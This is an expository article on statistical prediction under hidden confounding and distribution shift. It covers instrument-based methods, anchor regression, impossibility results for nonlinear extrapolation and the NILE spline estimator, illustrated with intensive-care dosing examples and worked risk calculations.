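# Control functions and independent instruments for prediction under hidden confounding and distribution shift

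## Predicting an outcome when a hidden cause also drives the inputs

Statistical prediction usually assumes that new data will look like old data. A regression method takes past records of covariates X (the inputs) and an outcome Y, finds the function of X that came closest to Y on average, and applies it to new cases. If the new cases come from another place or time, their distribution may differ from that of the records, a problem called distribution shift, and accuracy often falls. Distribution shift is especially troublesome under hidden confounding, where an unobserved variable H, the hidden confounder, influences both X and Y. Part of the association between X and Y in the training data is then due to H, and a change in how X comes about can weaken or remove that part. Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, describe real-world tabular data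 as a setting where shifts in hidden confounding drive the changes in distribution and existing methods often underperform.

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of 400,000 intensive care patients from nine databases on three continents to predict outcomes including the level of lactate in the blood, which is high when circulation fails. One of its motivating examples is vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. This effect should be much the same everywhere. But doctors give vasopressors to the sickest patients, so in the records the drugs are associated with higher mortality, and the strength of that association can change with a hospital's treatment policy. A predictor fitted in one set of hospitals may rely on the association and then fail in a hospital that prescribes differently.

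### The model

Let X be the dose of the drug, Y the lactate level, and H how ill the patient is, which no record captures in full. Let Z describe the hospital's prescribing policy. Z is an exogenous variable: an observed variable, independent of H, that moves X. If it affects Y only through X, it is also an instrument. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Boosted Control Functions*, write the model in two lines:

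X = MZ + V

Y = f0(X) + U

The matrix M (a single number if there is one dose and one policy variable) describes how Z moves X. V is the part of X that Z does not explain, which here is how far the patient's dose lies above or below what the hospital's policy alone would imply. The causal function f0 describes how Y responds when somebody sets X from outside, and U is everything else that affects Y. H has no separate term because it is part of both U and V. A very ill patient gets a higher dose than the policy implies and also has higher lactate for reasons unrelated to the drug, so U and V are correlated. Z is independent of the pair (U, V), and U and V both have mean zero.

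Test distributions come from interventions, which Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) define in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* as replacing the rule that generates one or more variables and leaving the other rules unchanged. Moving to a new hospital with a bolder prescribing policy is an intervention on Z. It changes the distribution of Z, and therefore that of X, but not M, f0 or the joint distribution of U and V.

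On the training distribution, no predictor has a lower expected squared error (risk) than the conditional mean of Y given X. Least squares estimates this conditional mean by picking the function with the smallest average squared error. But the conditional mean at X = x is f0(x) plus the average of U among patients with X = x, and that average is not zero. A patient on a high dose is probably very ill, and knowing this helps predict lactate even though the illness is not an effect of the drug.

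### One covariate, worked through

Suppose X = Z + V and Y = X + U, where Z and V are independent standard normal variables and U is V plus independent noise small enough to ignore in the arithmetic. The causal function is a line of slope 1.

The least-squares slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Since Y = Z + 2V, the covariance is 3, the variance of X is 2, and the slope is 1.5. The residual, Y − 1.5X, is 0.5V − 0.5Z, so the risk is 0.5. The causal slope leaves the residual V, so its risk on the training distribution is 1, twice that of least squares.

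If Z has variance k² at test time, the causal residual is still V and its risk is still 1, but the least-squares risk becomes 0.25 + 0.25k².

| Variance of Z at test time | Risk of slope 1.5 | Risk of slope 1 | Best slope for that distribution | Risk of the best slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 (training) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
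| 100 | 25.25 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

Least squares and f0 have equal risk when k² is 3, and at k = 10 the risk of least squares is about 25 times higher. A decomposition that Christiansen and colleagues use shows why. For any predictor f, the risk is the average of (f0(X) − f(X))², plus the average of U², plus twice the average of U(f0(X) − f(X)). For least squares, which has slope 1.5, these terms are 0.5, 1 and −1 on the training distribution. The last term is negative because least squares treats a high X as a sign of a high U. It depends only on how U and V vary together, so it stays at −1 however much Z varies. The first term, the penalty for departing from f0, is 0.25 times the variance of X, so it grows without limit as Z varies more.

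The fourth column of the table gives the best slope for each distribution, which is also the slope of the conditional mean of Y given X. It falls from 2 towards 1 as Z varies more, so a shift in Z changes both the distribution of X and the relation of Y to X. A high dose indicates a sick patient when hospitals all prescribe alike, but mostly indicates a liberal prescribing policy when hospitals differ widely. Much of the work on shifting inputs assumes that the distribution of Y given X stays fixed while X shifts. Under hidden confounding, that assumption fails even though the mechanism behind Y is unchanged. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) notes more generally that predictions from the observed causes can become unstable when a shift alters the distribution of the unobserved causes given the observed ones.

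Which slope to prefer depends on the shifts one expects. Predictors are usually compared by their worst-case risk, the largest risk over a stated set of test distributions. If the set puts no limit on the variance of Z, the slope 1.5 has infinite worst-case risk, and the causal slope has the lowest possible, 1. If the variance of Z can be at most 3, both slopes have worst-case risk 1, and the slope 1.25 has a lower one, 0.75. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for finding such intermediate slopes in linear models, and *Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) proves a similar guarantee for the K-class estimators, an older family from econometrics. Rothenhäusler and colleagues work through a similar example, with Y = X + 2H plus noise, where the least-squares slope is about 1.66 and the causal slope is 1. There too, the causal error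 stays constant as the shift in X grows, while the least-squares error starts lower and rises quickly.

### What the training data can determine

So far we have assumed that the causal slope is known. Christiansen and colleagues use the term distribution generalization for finding a predictor with the smallest possible worst-case risk from training data alone, which can be impossible. Suppose Z is not recorded, and X and Y are jointly normal with variances 2 and 5 and covariance 3. The same distribution also arises from a model without confounding, in which Y equals 1.5X plus independent noise of variance 0.5, so the causal slope is 1.5. We can't distinguish the two models from data on X and Y, however large the sample. The causal slope is therefore not identified, meaning that the distribution of the observed data does not determine it uniquely. Jakobsen gives a similar pair of models.

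Recording Z resolves the ambiguity. Z has a covariance of 1 with both X and Y, so Y rises by one unit for each unit that Z adds to X. In the rival model it would rise by 1.5. Two-stage least squares, the standard instrument method for linear models, regresses X on Z and then regresses Y on the fitted values of X. Those fitted values vary only with Z, which is independent of U, so the slope is the causal one, provided that Z moves X in as many independent directions as X has components.

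The problem is underidentified when the instrument Z varies too little to determine the causal function. For example, Z may be a single number describing a hospital's policy, while the covariates include dozens of doses and laboratory values. Even then, good prediction under shifts in Z may still be possible.

### The risk of any linear predictor

Let the causal function be linear with coefficient vector β, and consider a predictor with coefficient vector b. Its error direction is d = b − β. Substituting the model into the residual gives

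Y − b·X = U − d·V − d·MZ

where the dot is the usual inner product of two vectors. U and V average zero and are independent of Z, so when one squares the residual and takes the average, the cross term between U − d·V and d·MZ vanishes. This leaves

risk = E[(U − d·V)²] + E[(d·MZ)²]

where E stands for the average over the distribution in question. Z does not appear in E[(U − d·V)²], so that part is the same under every intervention on Z. E[(d·MZ)²] grows with Z: multiply Z by 10 and it becomes 100 times larger. It stays at zero only if d is orthogonal to every column of M, that is, to every direction in which Z moves X. In the one-covariate example d is 0.5 for least squares, and the formula returns 0.25 + 0.25k².

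When Z is a label for the hospital, the growing part has a concrete meaning, because d·MZ is constant within each hospital and equals the average residual there, up to sign. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, splits the risk in each environment into the squared average residual, which reflects how far the environment has shifted, and the variance of the residual, which reflects the environment's noise. A predictor with d orthogonal to the columns of M has the same average residual in every hospital.

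With a single covariate that Z moves, orthogonality forces d = 0 and leaves only the causal slope. With more covariates, a nonzero d can satisfy orthogonality. Take X1 = Z + V1 and X2 = V2, where V1 and V2 are independent with variance 1, and let Y = X1 + X2 + U with U = V1 + V2. X2 might be a laboratory value that reflects how ill the patient is but that prescribing policy does not affect. The causal coefficients are (1, 1), and their residual, U, has variance 2. The predictor X1 + 2·X2 has error direction d = (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the direction (1, 0) in which Z moves X. Its residual is V1, with variance 1, so its risk is half that of the causal function on the training distribution and stays at 1 whatever happens to Z.

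Both predictors are invariant functions, meaning that the residual Y − f(X) has the same distribution under every allowed shift. The causal function always has this property for shifts in Z, because its residual is U. The predictor X1 + 2·X2 also has the lowest training risk of all the invariant linear predictors here. Gnecco and colleagues call such a function the invariant most predictive function. It is a more useful target than the causal function for someone who only wants to predict.

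In a linear model, we can identify the invariant predictors by checking whether the residual Y − b·X is uncorrelated with Z. The covariance between Z and the residual depends only on the term −d·MZ, since U and V are independent of Z. If no component of Z is an exact linear combination of the others, this covariance is zero only when d is orthogonal to every column of M. In that case d·MZ is also zero, and the residual is just U − d·V. A residual uncorrelated with Z is therefore independent of Z, and its whole distribution, not only its average, stays the same under any intervention on Z. Among the predictors whose residuals are uncorrelated with Z, the one with the lowest training risk has a worst-case guarantee against arbitrarily strong shifts in Z.

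### Shifts that do not come through Z

The causal function's invariance covers only shifts that enter through Z, so it doesn't protect against a change in H. If the new hospital in the one-covariate example prescribes as before but takes sicker patients, V and U both rise by an amount t. The causal residual is then V + t, with risk 1 + t², and the least-squares residual is 0.5(V + t) − 0.5Z, with risk 0.5 + 0.25t². Least squares has the lower risk for every t. At t = 3, its risk is 2.75, compared with 10 for the causal function. Rothenhäusler and colleagues find the same ordering when they shift the hidden confounder in another example.

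It also matters whether the training data contain the direction of the shift. Suppose that in the two-covariate example a new hospital adds an independent quantity of variance k² to X2. The risk of X1 + 2·X2 rises to 1 + k², while the causal function's risk stays at 2. No one could have predicted this from the training data, because Z never affected X2 there. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) shows that, in general, the training data determine the worst-case risk when the test shifts lie within the span of the training shifts, and otherwise only narrow it to a set of possible values.

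Real hospitals probably violate the assumptions. Of the nine intensive-care databases, one comes from a children's hospital and another contains only patients with a suspected infection, so the hospital label can hardly be independent of how ill the patients are. Londschien and colleagues still found that penalising differences in average residual between databases improved predictions, most of all for the databases least like the training data. This is encouraging, but the result may not hold for other data. Christiansen and colleagues also consider interventions that act directly on X. Some of these remove its dependence on H entirely, and the case for predicting with the causal function is then stronger.

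### Why zero correlation is not enough for curves

The linear guarantees depend on linearity quite heavily. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, list the requirements of anchor regression as observed anchors (its name for exogenous variables), a linear model and additive shifts. In the argument above, linearity was what allowed the residual to separate into a piece with Z and a piece without. For a general predictor f the residual is

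Y − f(X) = U + f0(MZ + V) − f(MZ + V)

and here Z and V sit together inside f0 − f. How much V contributes to the residual can depend on the value of Z. A residual can therefore have no correlation with Z, or even the same average at every value of Z in the training data, and still depend on Z.

A small change to the one-covariate example shows how badly this can go. Keep X = Z + V and Y = X + U with U = V, but let Z take only the values 1 and −1, each half the time, as if there were two hospitals. Its variance is still 1. Among straight lines, only the causal slope has a residual uncorrelated with Z. Now allow curves, and consider

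f(x) = x + (x³ − 4x)/14

In the hospital with Z = 1, X averages 1 and X³ averages 4, so the added piece averages zero. In the other hospital both averages change sign, so the added piece still averages zero. The residual therefore has mean zero in both hospitals and is uncorrelated with any function of Z. The curve's training risk is about 0.86, below the causal function's 1, so a method that selects the most predictive function with an uncorrelated residual would choose the curve over the causal function. If the two values of Z then become 10 and −10, the causal function's risk is still 1, but the curve's risk rises to over 5,400.

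The residual has the same mean and variance in the two training hospitals, but its longer tail is on the negative side when Z = 1 and on the positive side when Z = −1. Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Exploiting Independent Instruments* that the usual moment restriction, which requires the residual to be uncorrelated with chosen functions of Z, is meant to detect shifts in the residual's mean. The mean does not shift here, so that restriction does not rule out this curve, but the stronger requirement that the residual be independent of Z would.

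Nonlinear functions raise a further problem that no condition on the residual can remove. A strong enough shift in Z can move X outside its training support, the region of values that X took with positive probability in training. Unlike a straight line, which two points determine everywhere, a curve that fits perfectly on the training support can take any values outside it.

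## What can and cannot be guaranteed for nonlinear functions

The linear guarantees do not carry over to curves as they stand, and Christiansen and colleagues worked out which guarantees remain. Their model keeps the equation for Y and replaces MZ with a function g of Z:

X = g(Z) + V

The other assumptions are unchanged.

A common approach to distribution shift is to guard against every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. Christiansen and colleagues instead consider the distributions that interventions produce, which can be very far from the training distribution. For example, adding 1,000 to every dose produces a distribution that is distant by any usual measure, but if f0 is a known straight line, f0 predicts as well on the new data as on the training data.

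The model only has to reproduce the training and test distributions, so its causal structure can be wrong. Suppose Y is a function of X1 plus noise, and another covariate, X2, is a function of Y plus noise. Treating the noise in Y as a hidden confounder of X2 and Y puts this system in the form above, and shifting X2 has the same effect in both versions. This reformulation does not cover direct interventions on Y. If the original system has further hidden variables, an intervention on X can also become a change in H, which the framework excludes.

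### One predictor for every model that fits

A model here is one complete choice of f0, g and the way H enters U and V. Many models can produce the same training distribution and disagree about the test distributions. Christiansen and colleagues therefore define distribution generalization as follows. It holds if, for every ε > 0, there is a function f* such that in every model that fits the training distribution,

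worst-case risk of f* ≤ lowest possible worst-case risk + ε

where both sides refer to the same model. The order matters: f* comes first and has to serve all the models, because nobody knows which one is true. The ε is there because the lowest value may be a limit that no single function reaches.

*Causal Inference in the Presence of Hidden Variables* (Christiansen, 2020) gives an example of how this can fail. In three linear models, X has variance 3, Y has variance 7 and their covariance is 4. Hidden variables account for part of the covariance in the first model, none of it in the second and all of it in the third, so the causal slopes are 1, 4/3 and 0. If the test hospitals assign X by lottery, with variance s², the best slope in each model is its causal slope β, and any other slope b has an excess risk of (b − β)²s². Every b is at least 2/3 away from either 0 or 4/3, so its excess risk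 is at least 4s²/9 in one of the models, and no predictor is near-optimal in all three.

Generalization holds if all the models that fit the training data agree on every test distribution. A predictor that is near-optimal for one of these models is then near-optimal for all of them.

### Removing or preserving the confounding

An intervention is confounding-removing if it makes X independent of H. For example, a randomized trial sets the dose by lottery, so a high dose no longer indicates a sick patient.

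An intervention on X is confounding-preserving if H still affects X, but only through the same V as in training. For example, if a hospital gives every patient two units more than the old rule prescribed, X becomes g(Z) + V + 2, and the sickest patients still get the highest doses. The new rule may also rescale V or combine it with fresh randomness, as long as it makes no other use of H.

Some interventions are both confounding-preserving and confounding-removing, such as giving every patient the same fixed dose. Christiansen and colleagues call a set of interventions well-behaved if all of them preserve the confounding or at least one removes it.

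### When the causal function is the best choice

The argument uses the risk decomposition from the one-covariate example, which holds under any intervention on X or Z:

risk of f = E[(f0(X) − f(X))²] + E[U²] + 2E[U(f0(X) − f(X))]

Under a confounding-removing intervention, X is independent of U. The last term is therefore the product of the means of U and f0(X) − f(X), which is zero because U has mean zero. The other terms sum to at least E[U²], so no predictor has a risk below E[U²] under that intervention. The causal function f0 has a risk of exactly E[U²] under every intervention in the set. So if the set contains a confounding-removing intervention, no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than f0.

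The worst-case criterion is so cautious that a single randomized trial among a thousand possible test hospitals is enough to make f0 optimal, however unlikely anyone thinks that trial is. But f0 need not be the only optimum. Suppose the set consists of the training distribution from the one-covariate example and a hospital that sets X to 0 for everyone. Every line through the origin has risk 1 in that hospital, so the least-squares slope of 1.5 has the same worst-case risk as the causal slope. For linear functions, Christiansen and colleagues show that the causal function is the unique optimum if the interventions make X vary without limit in every direction.

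If no intervention removes the confounding, another function may have a lower worst-case risk than f0. It cannot be very different from f0, though. Write D² for the average of (f0(X) − f(X))² under some intervention and s for the standard deviation of U. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term of the decomposition is at least −2Ds, so the risk of f is at least D² + s² − 2Ds. If f does no worse than f0 in the worst case, this can't exceed s². Hence D² ≤ 2Ds, so D is at most 2s, and

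E[(f0(X) − f(X))²] ≤ 4 Var(U)

under every intervention in the set. The one-covariate example can reach this limit. Hold Z at 0, so that X = V and Y = 2V. A slope of 3 leaves the residual −V, with the same risk of 1 as the causal slope, and the average squared gap between the two lines is exactly 4.

Using such a function requires knowing the set of interventions. In the one-covariate example, a slope of b has risk (2 − b)² + (1 − b)²k² when Z has variance k². A slope of 1.25 is best if k² can be at most 3, but if k² is 100 its risk is 6.8, compared with 1 for the causal function. Christiansen and colleagues use constant shifts to prove that a predictor that is optimal for shifts up to some size can become arbitrarily worse than f0 under larger shifts. If the real interventions all belong to the assumed set, the optimal predictor for that set does at least as well as f0.

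Jakobsen, who helped develop the framework, calls the non-causal optima highly susceptible to a misjudged set. That seems too strong for small errors. In this example, the slope of 1.25 loses its advantage only when k² reaches 7, more than twice the assumed maximum.

### Three impossibility results

The argument so far compares predictors within a known model. Christiansen and colleagues also prove that, without further restrictions, training data alone are not enough to identify a near-optimal predictor. Each proof constructs models that fit the same training data but require different predictors at test time.

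**Unconstrained interventions.** Suppose a new hospital prescribes strictly by illness, making the dose equal to H. Nobody recorded H, so nobody knows its scale. To make this precise, let e1, e2 and e3 be independent noise terms with variance 1, let H = σe1, and let

X = γZ + e2 + H/σ

Y = βX + e3 + H/σ

H/σ is just e1, so the training distribution is the same for every σ. In the new hospital, however, X equals σe1, and a predictor with slope b has risk

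((β − b)σ + 1)² + 1

Take β = 1. If σ is 1, the best slope is 2, with risk 1. If σ is 10, the best slope is 1.1, and a slope of 2 has risk 82. The causal slope has risk 2 for every σ, which is always 1 above the minimum, while the excess risk of any other slope can be made arbitrarily large by choosing σ. Hence no slope is near-optimal for every σ, even though the instrument Z identifies β (if γ is not zero). The intervention is not well-behaved, because it uses H directly rather than through V and leaves X dependent on H.

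**Continuous functions outside the training support.** Suppose the interventions are well-behaved but move X into a region with no training data, and f0 may be any continuous function. For any candidate predictor, we can construct another causal function that equals f0 on the training support, lies γ units above the candidate in the new region, and is continuous in between. This function fits the training data exactly as well as f0. If it is the true causal function, the candidate is off by γ for every patient in the new region, and γ can be arbitrarily large. For instance, if 1% of the test patients fall in that region and U has standard deviation 1, a gap of 111 units is enough to raise the candidate's excess risk above 100. This can happen even if the candidate is the true causal function in another model that fits the training data equally well.

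The formal result concerns the support of X, which is the whole real line when X is normally distributed. In practice, though, any finite sample covers only a bounded region, and Christiansen and colleagues point out that predicting beyond it requires restrictions on f0 even when the underlying distribution has full support.

**An unrestricted effect of Z on X.** Linearity of f0 alone doesn't rescue generalization when the shifts come through Z. Return to the one-covariate example with two hospitals, where Z is 1 or −1, and suppose a new hospital has Z = 2. The training data determine g(1) and g(−1), but if g can be any continuous function, they contain no information about g(2). In the new hospital a slope of b has risk

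(2 − b)² + (1 − b)²g(2)²

If g(2) is 2, the best slope is 1.2, with risk 0.8. If g(2) is 20, the same slope has risk 16.6. The causal slope has risk 1 in both cases, which is safe but not optimal. Again, any other slope can have arbitrarily large risk. The problem arises because we don't know how far the new policy moves the doses. It doesn't come from extrapolating f0, since V is normal here and X therefore has full support in training.

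This result matters for the hospital example because, if Z is a hospital label, every new hospital has a label that is not in the training data, and its effect on X could be anything. Anchor regression avoids the problem by assuming that Z acts linearly and limiting how strong the test shifts can be. Christiansen and colleagues use the result as part of their argument that such methods extend to nonlinear settings only under strong assumptions.

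The results also depend on the criterion used to judge a predictor. Distribution generalization compares f* with the best predictor in each model, which one could choose if the model were known. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* instead proposes minimizing the largest risk over all test distributions and all models that fit the training data. The paper analyzes this criterion for linear models with hidden confounding and a known limit on the size of the shifts. On gene expression data, its method's advantage over existing robust methods grew as more of the test data came from unseen environments.

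This criterion gives a clearer answer than distribution generalization in the constructions above. When the scale σ is unknown, the causal slope has worst-case risk 2 and every other slope has infinite worst-case risk. When g(2) is unknown, the causal slope has worst-case risk 1 and every other slope again has infinite worst-case risk, provided the training data identify f0. The causal function is therefore the right choice in both cases, although it is not near-optimal in every model. For continuous functions outside the support, every predictor still has infinite worst-case risk.

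### Assumptions that make generalization possible

The positive results answer the impossibility results fairly directly. The table gives sufficient conditions, and "well-behaved" has the meaning defined above.

| Intervention | Test values of X | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| On X, well-behaved | Inside the training support | Training data identify f0 on the support |
| On X, well-behaved | Partly outside it | The same, and the values of f0 on the support determine it everywhere |
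| On Z | Inside the training support | Training data identify f0 on the support, and g at all training and test values of Z |
| On Z | Partly outside it | All of the above |

Under confounding-removing interventions, the causal function is optimal and the training data identify it wherever the test data fall, so we don't need to know the test distribution.

If all the interventions preserve the confounding, f0 may not be optimal. Someone who knows f0 and g can still look for the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk, by computing the test distribution under each intervention. They can calculate U = Y − f0(X) and V = X − g(Z) for each training patient, and so learn the joint distribution of Z, U and V. If an intervention gives every patient two more units, X becomes X + 2 and the outcome becomes f0(X + 2) + U. Support matters because this calculation needs the value of f0 at X + 2. Interventions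 on Z work the same way once g is known at the new values, because they change g(Z) but not V.

Whether f0 can be identified on the support depends on the instrument. For a curve with p unknown parameters, the usual moment restrictions must use at least p functions of Z. Few such functions are available with only two hospitals, which is why averages alone failed to rule out the cubic curve earlier. g is easy to identify where Z has training data, because g(Z) is the average of X given Z and continuity determines g at isolated gaps. Beyond the training values of Z, g needs a separate extrapolation rule.

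Minimizing the worst-case risk does not always require identifying f0. The linear case showed this, and it is also true when Z is a hospital label and the test data only mix the known hospitals in new proportions. The training data then show the distribution of X and Y in each hospital, and a predictor's worst-case risk is its largest risk in any one of them. Christiansen and colleagues offer no general result for nonlinear functions that the instrument does not identify. Gnecco and colleagues designed the boosted control function for that case.

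The most important assumption is that the values of f0 on the support determine it everywhere, and we cannot test this with data. It holds for polynomials of a fixed degree, provided X takes enough different values. It also holds for smooth functions that continue as straight lines beyond the support. NILE, the estimator that Christiansen and colleagues propose, uses this straight-line rule. Jakobsen notes that any other rule would also work if the values on the support fix the rest. This is mathematically correct, but two such rules can give very different predictions for the same new patient, and the guarantee holds only for the rule that f0 actually follows.

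### Test points just outside the support

A milder assumption is that f0 cannot change too fast. Suppose its slope never exceeds K in absolute value and every test value of X lies within distance d of the training support. Generalization then holds approximately. Take any predictor f* that equals f0 on the support and obeys the same slope limit. Moving a distance d from the nearest support point, f0 can rise by at most dK and f* can fall by at most dK, so the two differ by at most 2dK. Put this gap into the decomposition of the risk, with s again the standard deviation of U. The squared gap contributes at most 4d²K², and by Cauchy–Schwarz the cross term contributes at most 4dKs. If the set contains a confounding-removing intervention, so that the lowest possible worst-case risk is s², it follows that

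excess worst-case risk ≤ 4d²K² + 4dKs

With K = 2, d = 0.5 and s = 1, both terms are 4 and the bound is 8. The irreducible risk is 1, so the worst-case risk could be as high as 9 under this guarantee, nine times the best possible. This bound is very loose for a test point half a unit beyond the data. If every intervention removes the confounding, the cross term drops out and the bound falls to 4. If all interventions preserve the confounding, the bound is 12d²K² + 32dKs, which is 44 here, even for a predictor that is exactly optimal in one of the models that fit.

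Close to the support, the larger term is 4dKs, which shrinks only in proportion to d, although Christiansen and colleagues describe the excess as growing with the square of the distance. Reducing the bound from 8 to 0.1 would require test points within about 0.012 of the support.

The paper leaves open whether its bounds are sharp. A contrived example comes arbitrarily close to the bound of 8. Let Z be uniform between −3 and 3, let V be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let U = V and X = Z + V, so the support of X runs from −4 to 4. Let f0 be zero on the support and continue from each end with slope 2, and let f* = −f0. Both functions need slight rounding at the corners to be smooth. One test hospital sets X to 4.5V and another assigns X at random within the support. In the first, f0(X) = V and f*(X) = −V, so the outcome is Y = f0(X) + U = 2V. The residual of f* is then 3V, and its risk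 is 9.

The bound is loose because it allows any f* that fits on the support, including one that bends away from f0 outside it, not because the derivation is flawed. With a single covariate whose support is an interval, extending f* as a constant outside the interval keeps it within dK of f0. The same argument then gives a tighter bound of d²K² + 2dKs, which is 3 in the example.

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, take the slope limit K from the data. They assume that a function's derivatives of some chosen order are no more extreme outside the support than inside it, and derive upper and lower limits for the function's value at any point. The two limits coincide on the support and generally move apart with distance from it. The method is meant for conditional averages and similar functions, which differ from f0 under hidden confounding.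 They note that it also applies to causal questions, under the causal assumptions those questions already require. Here, that means an instrument that identifies f0 on the support.

Suppose f0(x) = x² and the training data cover the interval from 0 to 1. Slopes on this interval range from 0 to 2, so the first-order version puts f0(1.5) between 1 and 2. The true value is 2.25 because the slope keeps rising beyond the data. The second-order version uses the second derivative, which is 2 everywhere, and gives exactly 2.25. If f0 instead continued from x = 1 as a straight line with slope 2, its value at 1.5 would be 2 and the second-order version would be wrong, but the training data would be the same.

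## NILE: a nonlinear instrument method with linear extrapolation

If at least one intervention removes the confounding, the causal function f0 is an optimal predictor, so a method can try to estimate it directly. Most nonlinear instrument methods estimate f0 only on the training support. Christiansen and colleagues designed NILE (Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator) to predict outside the support as well. NILE uses the moment restriction to estimate f0 inside the support. Extrapolation is impossible without an assumption about f0, so NILE assumes that f0 continues as a straight line outside the support.

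### A curve with straight ends

In NILE, X and Z are single numbers. On an interval from a to b that contains the training data, the predictor is a spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that join at fixed points called knots. Every such curve is a weighted sum of k fixed, bump-shaped functions:

f(x) = θ1B1(x) + … + θkBk(x)

Beyond b, the curve continues along its tangent:

f(x) = f(b) + f′(b)(x − b)

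The same rule applies below a. The k coefficients therefore determine f everywhere, which is necessary for generalization outside the training support. The later method by Gnecco and colleagues has the same requirement, unless the test data stay within the training support.

In practice, a and b are the smallest and largest values of X in the sample, so the slope of each line depends on the region where data are sparsest. Any error in that slope causes a prediction error that grows with distance from the boundary. If the estimated slope at b is wrong by 0.5, a prediction two units beyond b is wrong by an extra 1.

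*Engression* (2023) shows that extrapolation is also possible under a different assumption, that noise is added to X before the nonlinear function is applied, so that Y = g(X + noise). Outcomes near the edge of the support then carry information about g beyond the edge, and the estimator is consistent up to a distance that depends on the noise level. NILE cannot use this information because its model adds the error U after applying f0.

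### As many instruments as coefficients

The moment restriction gives one equation for each function C of Z:

E[C(Z)(Y − f(X))] = 0

Each equation is linear in the coefficients, so finding k coefficients takes at least k equations. NILE gets these equations from a single instrument Z by applying k spline functions to it and treating each result as a separate instrument.

The two-hospital example shows why this can work and when it fails. There X = Z + V and Y = X + V, where V is standard normal and Z is 1 or −1. Suppose we look for a predictor of the form αx + βx³. Using Z itself as the instrument gives

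α + 4β = 1

The causal function, with α = 1 and β = 0, satisfies this equation, but so does the misleading cubic curve with β = 1/14. Adding Z³ as a second instrument doesn't help, because Z³ equals Z when Z is 1 or −1. If Z is instead standard normal, the instruments Z and Z³ give two different equations:

α + 6β = 1

3α + 24β = 3

Their only solution is α = 1 and β = 0.

In general, an instrument with m distinct values can identify at most m coefficients in this way, so identifying a flexible curve requires an instrument closer to a continuous measure of prescribing policy. The independence restriction can identify more coefficients with an instrument that has few values, but NILE does not use it.

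### The objective

Two-stage least squares, which would choose the coefficients that make the residual as unpredictable from Z as possible, works poorly in finite samples when there are many spline functions. If there are as many functions of Z as observations, they can reproduce any residual exactly, and two-stage least squares gives the same answer as ordinary least squares, including its confounding bias. Christiansen and colleagues also note that two-stage least squares has no finite moments when there are exactly as many instruments as coefficients, so occasional estimates are extremely far off.

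NILE instead minimizes the sum of three terms:

Σ(Yi − f(Xi))² + λ Σ r(Zi)² + γ ∫ f″(x)² dx

- The first term is the ordinary squared error on the training data.
- In the second term, r(Z) is the part of the residual that a smoothed spline regression can predict from Z. The weight λ determines how heavily NILE penalizes it.
- The third term penalizes curvature. This matters because V blurs the effect of Z on X, so that very wiggly curves can have residuals almost as hard to predict from Z as those of f0.

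We can see what λ does by going back to the first one-covariate example, where Z is standard normal, and allowing only straight lines. With unlimited data, the slope that minimizes the first two terms is

1 + 1/(2 + λ)

This is the least-squares slope of 1.5 when λ is 0, and it approaches the causal slope of 1 as λ grows. At λ = 2 it is 1.25, which was the best slope when the variance of Z could be at most 3. The slopes match because of a result that Jakobsen and Peters (2020) prove in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*. In linear models, a fixed λ gives the lowest worst-case risk over shifts in Z that keep the average of Z² at or below 1 + λ times its training value. Christiansen and colleagues' guarantee for curves concerns f0, and estimating f0 under confounding requires λ to grow with the sample size. They do not prove a similar guarantee for curves at a fixed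 λ.

### Choosing the weight

The rule for λ comes from PULSE, the linear estimator that Jakobsen and Peters propose. It takes the smallest λ at which a statistical test no longer rejects the hypothesis that the residual is uncorrelated with the instruments. The estimate therefore stays as close to least squares as the test permits. The full algorithm is:

1. Set a and b to the extreme values of X in the sample, and build k cubic spline functions of X and k of Z with equally spaced knots.
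2. Choose the smoothing penalties for both sets of splines by tenfold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on nine tenths of the data and measures the error on the rest.
3. Search for the smallest λ that passes the test at the 5% level.
4. Multiply γ by 1 + λ, since the error terms now have more weight and the old γ would smooth too little. Then fit the curve.

If no λ passes, the user can fall back on two-stage least squares.

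The original PULSE test had low power in numerical experiments with many spline functions, so it often missed real correlation. NILE's default test therefore uses a slightly stronger hypothesis, that the residual has mean zero and the same variance at every value of Z. The test still mainly checks for a smooth change in the residual's mean.

The rule is good at stabilizing estimates but less good at protecting against confounding bias. If Z hardly moves X, almost any curve passes the test and λ stays near zero. NILE then avoids the erratic estimates that weak instruments often produce, and Jakobsen and Peters found a similar benefit for PULSE in simulations. But the fit is then close to least squares and has most of its confounding bias, so passing the test is weak evidence that the bias is gone.

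### What the consistency result guarantees

Christiansen and colleagues prove that NILE's worst-case risk converges in probability to the lowest possible value as the sample grows. The main conditions are:

- f0 belongs to the assumed class, with the correct interval, spline functions and straight ends.
- Three matrices have full rank: the average products of the X splines with each other, of the Z splines with each other, and of the Z splines with the X splines. The last of these makes the k moment equations have a single solution.
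- The set of interventions contains at least one that removes the confounding.
- The average of X² has a finite upper limit over all the interventions. Without one, even a tiny error in the slope of a straight end could produce an unlimited risk.

There are also conditions on the test. It must eventually reject any fixed set of wrong coefficients, and some finite λ must pass it.

Because f0 is optimal here, the proof only has to show that the estimated coefficients converge to the true ones. With confounding, the estimate for any fixed λ converges to the wrong coefficients, just as the slope 1 + 1/(2 + λ) never equals 1. With enough data the test rejects them, so the chosen λ must keep growing. The penalty on predictable residuals, which is minimized at f0, then dominates the objective. Without confounding, λ may stay small, but least squares already converges to f0 and a positive λ doesn't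 change that.

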